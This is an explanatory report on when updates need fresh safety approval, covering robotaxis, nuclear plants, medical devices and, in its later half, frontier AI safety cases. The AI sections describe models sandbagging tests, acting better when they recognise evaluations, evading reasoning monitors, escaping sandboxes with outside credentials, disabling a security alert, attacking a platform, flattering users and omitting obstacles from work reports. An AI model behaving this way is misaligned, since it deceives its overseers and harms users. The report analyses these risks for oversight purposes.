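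Suppose the cars meet 300 closures in these tests and handle all of them correctly. By the 3/n limit, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident that they fail at fewer than one closure in 100. But if the cars in service met 1,000 closures a month, a failure rate just under that limit would still send cars into closed lanes almost ten times a month. The cars would need to handle 3,000 closures without a failure for Waymo to be equally confident that the rate was below one a month.

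The DMV would also need to know how Waymo counted failures. If a specialist takes over because the car is heading for the cones, that counts as a failure even if the car never enters the lane. The closures should include some traffic breaks and some closures that aren't on any map. Simulation can supply rare cases, but after two rounds of repairs that didn't last, the department has good reason to ask for real cases as well.

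### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

California's list covers where, when and how fast a car drives, so an ordinary software update never reaches the regulator. American nuclear plants work under a rule that looks at the effects of a change instead. Known as 10 CFR 50.59, it lets a plant alter its equipment or procedures without permission if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence alone and passes eight tests. (The changed-product rule for aircraft also depends partly on effects.) The plant needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change would:

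1. make an accident in the plant's safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
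7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
8. depart from the methods that engineers used in the safety analysis.

If the answer to all eight questions is no, the plant's operator can make the change. The operator must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years, so inspectors can check the operator's reasoning afterwards.

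The NRC adopted the word "minimal" in 1999, when it relaxed older wording that in effect ruled out any increase in risk. Under industry guidance on radiation doses, an increase is minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. A plant could therefore make seven changes in a row, each using a tenth of the remaining gap, and use up more than half of the original gap without the NRC having to review any of them in advance.

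Plants also answer the questions themselves. The San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011, largely under this rule, although the new ones had a different design. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of service. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to examine whether the plant should have applied for an amendment.

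For driverless cars, the move to freeways would have gone to a regulator under the fifth question, because a car that stops or strays at 65 mph can cause accidents that are impossible at 25. The questions would have been less useful for Waymo's August 2025 release, which made cars drive on past school buses. Engineers who didn't foresee how the new predictions would interact with an old feature could honestly have answered no to all eight.

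Neural networks pose the opposite problem. Nobody can rule out that a retrained network will go wrong in a new way, so a cautious engineer would have to answer yes to the sixth question for every retraining. Each one would then need approval, which the rule is meant to avoid.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. In this plan, a company describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the company later makes one of those changes as promised, it doesn't have to apply again.

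In its guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, the FDA asks a company to do three things. First, the company should describe each planned change specifically enough for someone to test it. For example, it might plan to retrain a program that reads scans so that the program works with another make of scanner. Second, it should write a protocol for making the change that covers how it will collect data and keep test data separate from training data, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will install the update and tell users. Third, it should assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

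The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If the retrained model misses its targets, the company can't install it under the plan. When another company wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with such a plan, the law requires it to use the version the FDA originally cleared, not one since changed under the plan. This helps prevent a long series of small losses from adding up.

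There is little evidence yet on how well these plans work. The FDA's public summaries can show that a device has one, but a company that stays within its plan doesn't file a new application for each update, so outsiders can't easily count the updates or compare their results with those of devices that went back to the FDA for review. The EU AI Act similarly doesn't count changes that a provider planned in the original assessment as substantial modifications, but its high-risk rules are too new to have produced results.

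The approach would suit some changes to driverless cars. The company that retrained its pedestrian detector could have agreed a plan with a regulator in advance. The plan might have allowed retraining on new recordings if the new detector did at least as well as the old one in every kind of weather, on test recordings held by an outside assessor. A regulator's expert might then have noticed how few of the recordings showed people with umbrellas.

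A plan of this kind works best when a component has one job and engineers can define success. It is harder to write for a network that does all the driving, because the tests would have to cover everything the car does. Such a plan also can't cover a move to freeways, because that changes how the car is used.

### Approval first or correction later

The strongest argument against requiring prior approval is delay. Waymo installed its school bus fix on every car within 18 days of deciding to issue it. The CPUC's approval in 2026 took 198 days. If the fix had needed an approval that took as long, the old software would have stayed on the road until the middle of the following May. Part of those 198 days passed before Waymo supplemented its request, and a regulator could handle urgent repairs faster. Even so, any wait for approval would give companies a reason to put off small improvements.

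Regulators may also lack the expertise to make waiting for their approval worthwhile. Boeing's staff heavily outnumbered the FAA office that oversaw their certification work, and the CPUC's approval of freeway driving didn't prevent the incidents that followed. California's new requirements might not have prevented them either. If a car strays into a closed lane once every 100,000 freeway miles, a company that drives 25,000 test miles has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing it. Testing the cars at several hundred real or staged closures would be a much better check.

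Fixing a problem afterwards leaves other people exposed to it in the meantime. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in a Waymo in May when it sped through a construction zone with police chasing it, and he told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. The workers in the zone were also exposed, though unlike the passengers they hadn't chosen to use the car. Neither recall began until cars had driven into closed lanes about a dozen times.

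The delay caused by a review is also a weaker objection when the change is a new use rather than a repair. People on city streets were no less safe while Waymo stayed off freeways, and the company waited 20 months after the CPUC's approval before taking riders on them. Officials could have used that time to ask how the cars handled closed ramps, cones and traffic breaks, without delaying the launch. Approval failed here because nobody made it depend on the right tests, which is a reason to improve the approval process rather than abandon it.

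Regulators could reasonably let operators restrict their service or repair a known defect at once, as long as they report it. Operating on a new type of road would need approval, based on tests of the hazards found there. Retraining the system falls between these two cases. Agreeing on a plan with the regulator in advance seems the most promising way to handle it, though the evidence from medicine is still thin.

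American rules only partly follow this division. Once Waymo has a remedy for recall 26E-086, it will have to convince the DMV before its driverless cars return to California's freeways, but federal law doesn't require it to convince anyone before they return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

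## How AI developers carry a safety argument from one model to the next

Companies that build general AI models must also decide whether an update needs a fresh safety argument, and they have less to base that decision on than a robotaxi company does. People use the same model for homework, programming and running other software, so it has no clear operational design domain. The harms that worry developers most, such as help with a biological weapon, are too rare to produce anything like a crash rate. New versions also come quickly. Anthropic published its safety findings on Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and had released Fable 5.2 by 10 November.

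### From "it can't" to "it won't"

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They described four arguments a developer might make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

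Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started work on safety cases the same year. Its staff and outside researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers serious help with hacking. The developer breaks an attack into tasks, tests the model on simplified versions and argues that a model which fails those would also fail the real ones. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl and colleagues argued that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release, and offered safety cases as one way to do it.

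Some safety arguments carry over to an updated model better than others. An argument that a model is unable to do something still holds if the new model is no more capable. An argument that relies on controls holds only if the new model is no better at getting round them. An argument that a model is trustworthy depends on its training, which an update changes.

The argument that a model is incapable of serious harm is the easiest to carry over to the next model, but developers can use it less and less. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had judged Critical for cybersecurity. The inability argument doesn't apply to that model's hacking skills, so its safety depends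 on its safeguards and its behaviour.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI turned to safety cases after an accident in July 2026, when one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, while trying to complete a task. In August, tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking, and the company paused work on it until stricter security was in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

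In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model.

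OpenAI introduced safety cases in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of one for each model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, requires the reports to cover every public model and some that only staff can use. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the analysis is good enough.

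Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out much of its argument as numbered claims, like a safety case. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals that affect their behaviour in general) that nobody has noticed. The report supports it in four ways:

| Evidence | How unlikely it makes hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
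| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four lines of support would justify alone, which is sound if the four are independent. Suppose two methods would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If their failures are independent, both will miss it only one time in 25, but if they fail for the same reason, both could miss it as often as one time in five. Experience with earlier models comes partly from earlier alignment tests, so a model that behaves well only when tested could make both that experience and the new alignment tests misleading.

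### The argument from similarity

Suppose a developer has released Model A and wants to release Model B, a retrained version. It might reason like this:

1. Model A was safe enough, and people have used it widely without serious harm.
2. Model B is not notably more capable, so it can do little that Model A couldn't.
3. Model B scores no worse on tests of its behaviour and safeguards.
4. People will use Model B with the same tools, permissions and safeguards.
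5. Model B is therefore safe enough too.

Developers tend to use parts of this argument alongside new tests, and they often leave the fourth step unstated. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's account of the models' tests and risks, compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the card by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes its finding that the new models and GPT-6 Astra performed similarly on most alignment tests.

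Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closer to the full argument. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model still fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, so it released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. But because the new model was more capable at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin there, even though this meant blocking some harmless requests.

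A developer that uses good experience with old models to support new ones has to count bad experience against them as well. Anthropic did this in the same card, raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### Who decides that two models are similar

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. It defined this as four times the effective computing power used in training, or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The current policy instead calls for a separate analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. The company can analyse similar models together if it justifies the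 grouping.

A fixed multiple of computing power is a crude measure, since a small change in training can produce a large change in ability. But staff with a release date to meet can't dispute it as easily as the word "significantly". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle a doubtful comparison, because the extra analysis doesn't depend on settling whether the model is below the threshold.

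The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rule. It is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if:

- it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
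- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- it knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would increase the risk.

The developer must also know the reference model well, and that model must normally have been through the full risk assessment. Comparing each new model with a fully assessed one should limit the drift that a chain of comparisons allows. A developer that meets these conditions can skip outside evaluation of the new model for that risk.

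The third condition covers the step that developers often leave unstated. A model with the same scores as the earlier model but new permissions doesn't automatically qualify. However, the condition covers only known differences, and a developer that tests less will find fewer of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, more simply requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The state doesn't have to approve the release. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.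 OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European rules.

| Rules | What calls for new work | Who makes the first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that one used internally poses significantly greater risks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from an update, or new conditions of use that make the old assessment inapplicable | OpenAI |
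| EU code | Any model that doesn't qualify as similarly safe or safer needs outside evaluation, with limited exceptions | The developer |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model needs a published report | The developer, under its own published criteria |

### Where the comparison can fail

The clean record in the first step is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If a company has released ten models and none has caused a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance that a similar model would cause one is still about 26 per cent. Counting conversations instead of models makes the record look much longer, but most conversations, like a robotaxi's miles on an empty road, include no opportunity for a catastrophe.

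The second step is to show that the new model is not notably more capable, and testers may disagree about this. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge at the High level. Mowshowitz reports that one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. The disagreement could also be due to differences between the tests. In both cases, a similar score on one set of tests is weak evidence that the model's capabilities have not changed.

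Abilities may also appear suddenly, as Anthropic's risk report notes in its list of limitations. A developer can allow for this by requiring a model to score well below a danger level, so that the next version can improve without reaching it. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a margin wide enough for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this.

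A small improvement in capability can still cross a safety threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an exercise in which graders estimated that biology teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz considers the overall improvement modest and agrees that the model didn't cross Anthropic's next threshold, but he asks what number would have done so. Unless Anthropic sets that number in advance, it can call every increase modest.

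A developer that uses similarity between models to carry over reassuring results can't dismiss that similarity when the results are worrying. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz argues that Mythos 5.2 is close enough in ability for the result to matter. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, because faster research doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same factor.

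New tools and permissions can undermine the fourth step even if the model stays the same. An agent that can change computer settings may act on a misunderstood instruction, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, summarised by the Japanese site HeadTopics, a user told an internal agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert. Tests in which the model could only write text would not have revealed this behaviour.

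### A model that recognises the test

The third step compares test scores, which are useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Suppose Model A recognises 20 per cent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It misbehaves in 4 per cent of the rest, so its overall misbehaviour rate is 3.2 per cent. Model B recognises 60 per cent of tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 8 per cent of the rest, so its overall rate is also 3.2 per cent. The developer sees no change, although Model B is twice as likely to misbehave when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

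GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each generation, similar scores mean that safety is getting worse. This argument holds only if models behave better when they recognise a test, and the scores can't show whether they do.

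Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are a harder case to judge. The company tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

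| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. To explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5, suspicion would have to have prevented about 92 per cent of the escapes. Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing suspicion less often, which suggests that better training explains at least some of the improvement, though the scores aren't enough to determine how much.

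Developers can make tests harder to recognise. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI replays anonymised real conversations to compare how models behave. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests too often. A developer could also report separate scores for runs in which the model showed no suspicion, although it might still have recognised the test.

Outsiders are starting to check parts of these safety arguments. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal resources. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions. Two of the claims are that models haven't attempted this during internal use and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. A safety record with no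 known attempts is weak evidence unless attempts would be detectable, because a model that hid its attempts would also leave a clean record.

The assessors' access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

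### Why developers compare anyway

Developers can fairly reply that comparisons between models are the best evidence they have. Nobody knows what a 3 per cent escape rate in an artificial sandbox implies about behaviour outside it, but a fall from 39 per cent to 3 per cent on the same scenarios is informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that fixed tests become outdated as models change, but defends them as a way to find regressions and compare model generations.

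Repeating every test in full would also be wasteful. The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 gave expert teams 16 hours for each scenario, and a company that repeated it after correcting a formatting fault would use up scarce experts' time and learn nothing. Safeguard tests take fewer resources, and their results are more likely to change. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.2's safeguards had become easier for users to get around during development, and the company adjusted the models. It would have missed the problem if it had assumed that similar models have similar safeguards.

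Developers therefore need to work out which evidence an update could have changed. HeadTopics reports OpenAI's warning that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for a more capable one. For a small update, developers might reasonably keep the expensive evidence about capabilities and repeat the tests of behaviour, but only if those tests measure the behaviour that changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

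OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. The update that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made it very sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong and acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

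OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through several checks:

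- **Automated tests** of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of behaviour, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and didn't stop the release.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of its good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

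The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval, then took approval as a sign that the training had worked. Flattery wins approval, so a flattering model does well by that standard. The expert testers' reaction was vague, but it was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on a test somebody had thought to write in advance.

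By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because the previous version was still available and working.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some users an optional early trial. It said it would announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done this time because it expected the effect to be small.

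That expectation matters for the laws that came later, because a developer that considers an update subtle is unlikely to call it a substantial modification under SB 53. The update might also have met the EU code's test for a similarly safe model, since a model can become more flattering without scoring higher on tests of hacking or biological weapons. Both sets of rules concentrate on the gravest risks, so a model can become worse for its users and still be covered by the existing safety argument.

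The process has improved in at least one respect, because this time OpenAI measured the regression and published it. In a section of the GPT-6.2 system card, the company reports that in its tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI still released the models, so the remaining disagreement is about how serious a regression has to be to stop a release.

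### Dynamic safety cases

A developer that reviews its safety argument only at each release may miss changes in between. Users can connect a model to new tools or find a way round its safeguards even when the model stays the same. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed keeping an AI model's safety case up to date with safety performance indicators and checkable arguments, both borrowed from safety work on driverless cars.

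Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a model can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, because the model succeeded in only 1 per cent of trials. The developer sets an alert for a success rate of 5 per cent and repeats the trials whenever better tools for controlling the model appear. If a new tool raises the rate to 12 per cent, the alert system marks the claim as doubtful, along with every conclusion that depends on it. Staff then decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

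Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated dynamic safety cases on a template for cyber risks, and stressed that the initial argument still has to be correct. A dynamic case can detect only the problems that its indicators measure. If OpenAI had connected one to its tests in April 2025, it would not have flagged sycophancy, because no test tracked it. A model could also keep the indicator below its limit by deliberately doing badly in the cyberattack trials.

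No developer appears to have published a trial of such a system on a model in public use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the wider debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". A useful trial would follow one model through several updates and changes of tools. It would count how often the system flagged a claim that had become false and how often it raised a false alarm, and record which failures people found before the system did.
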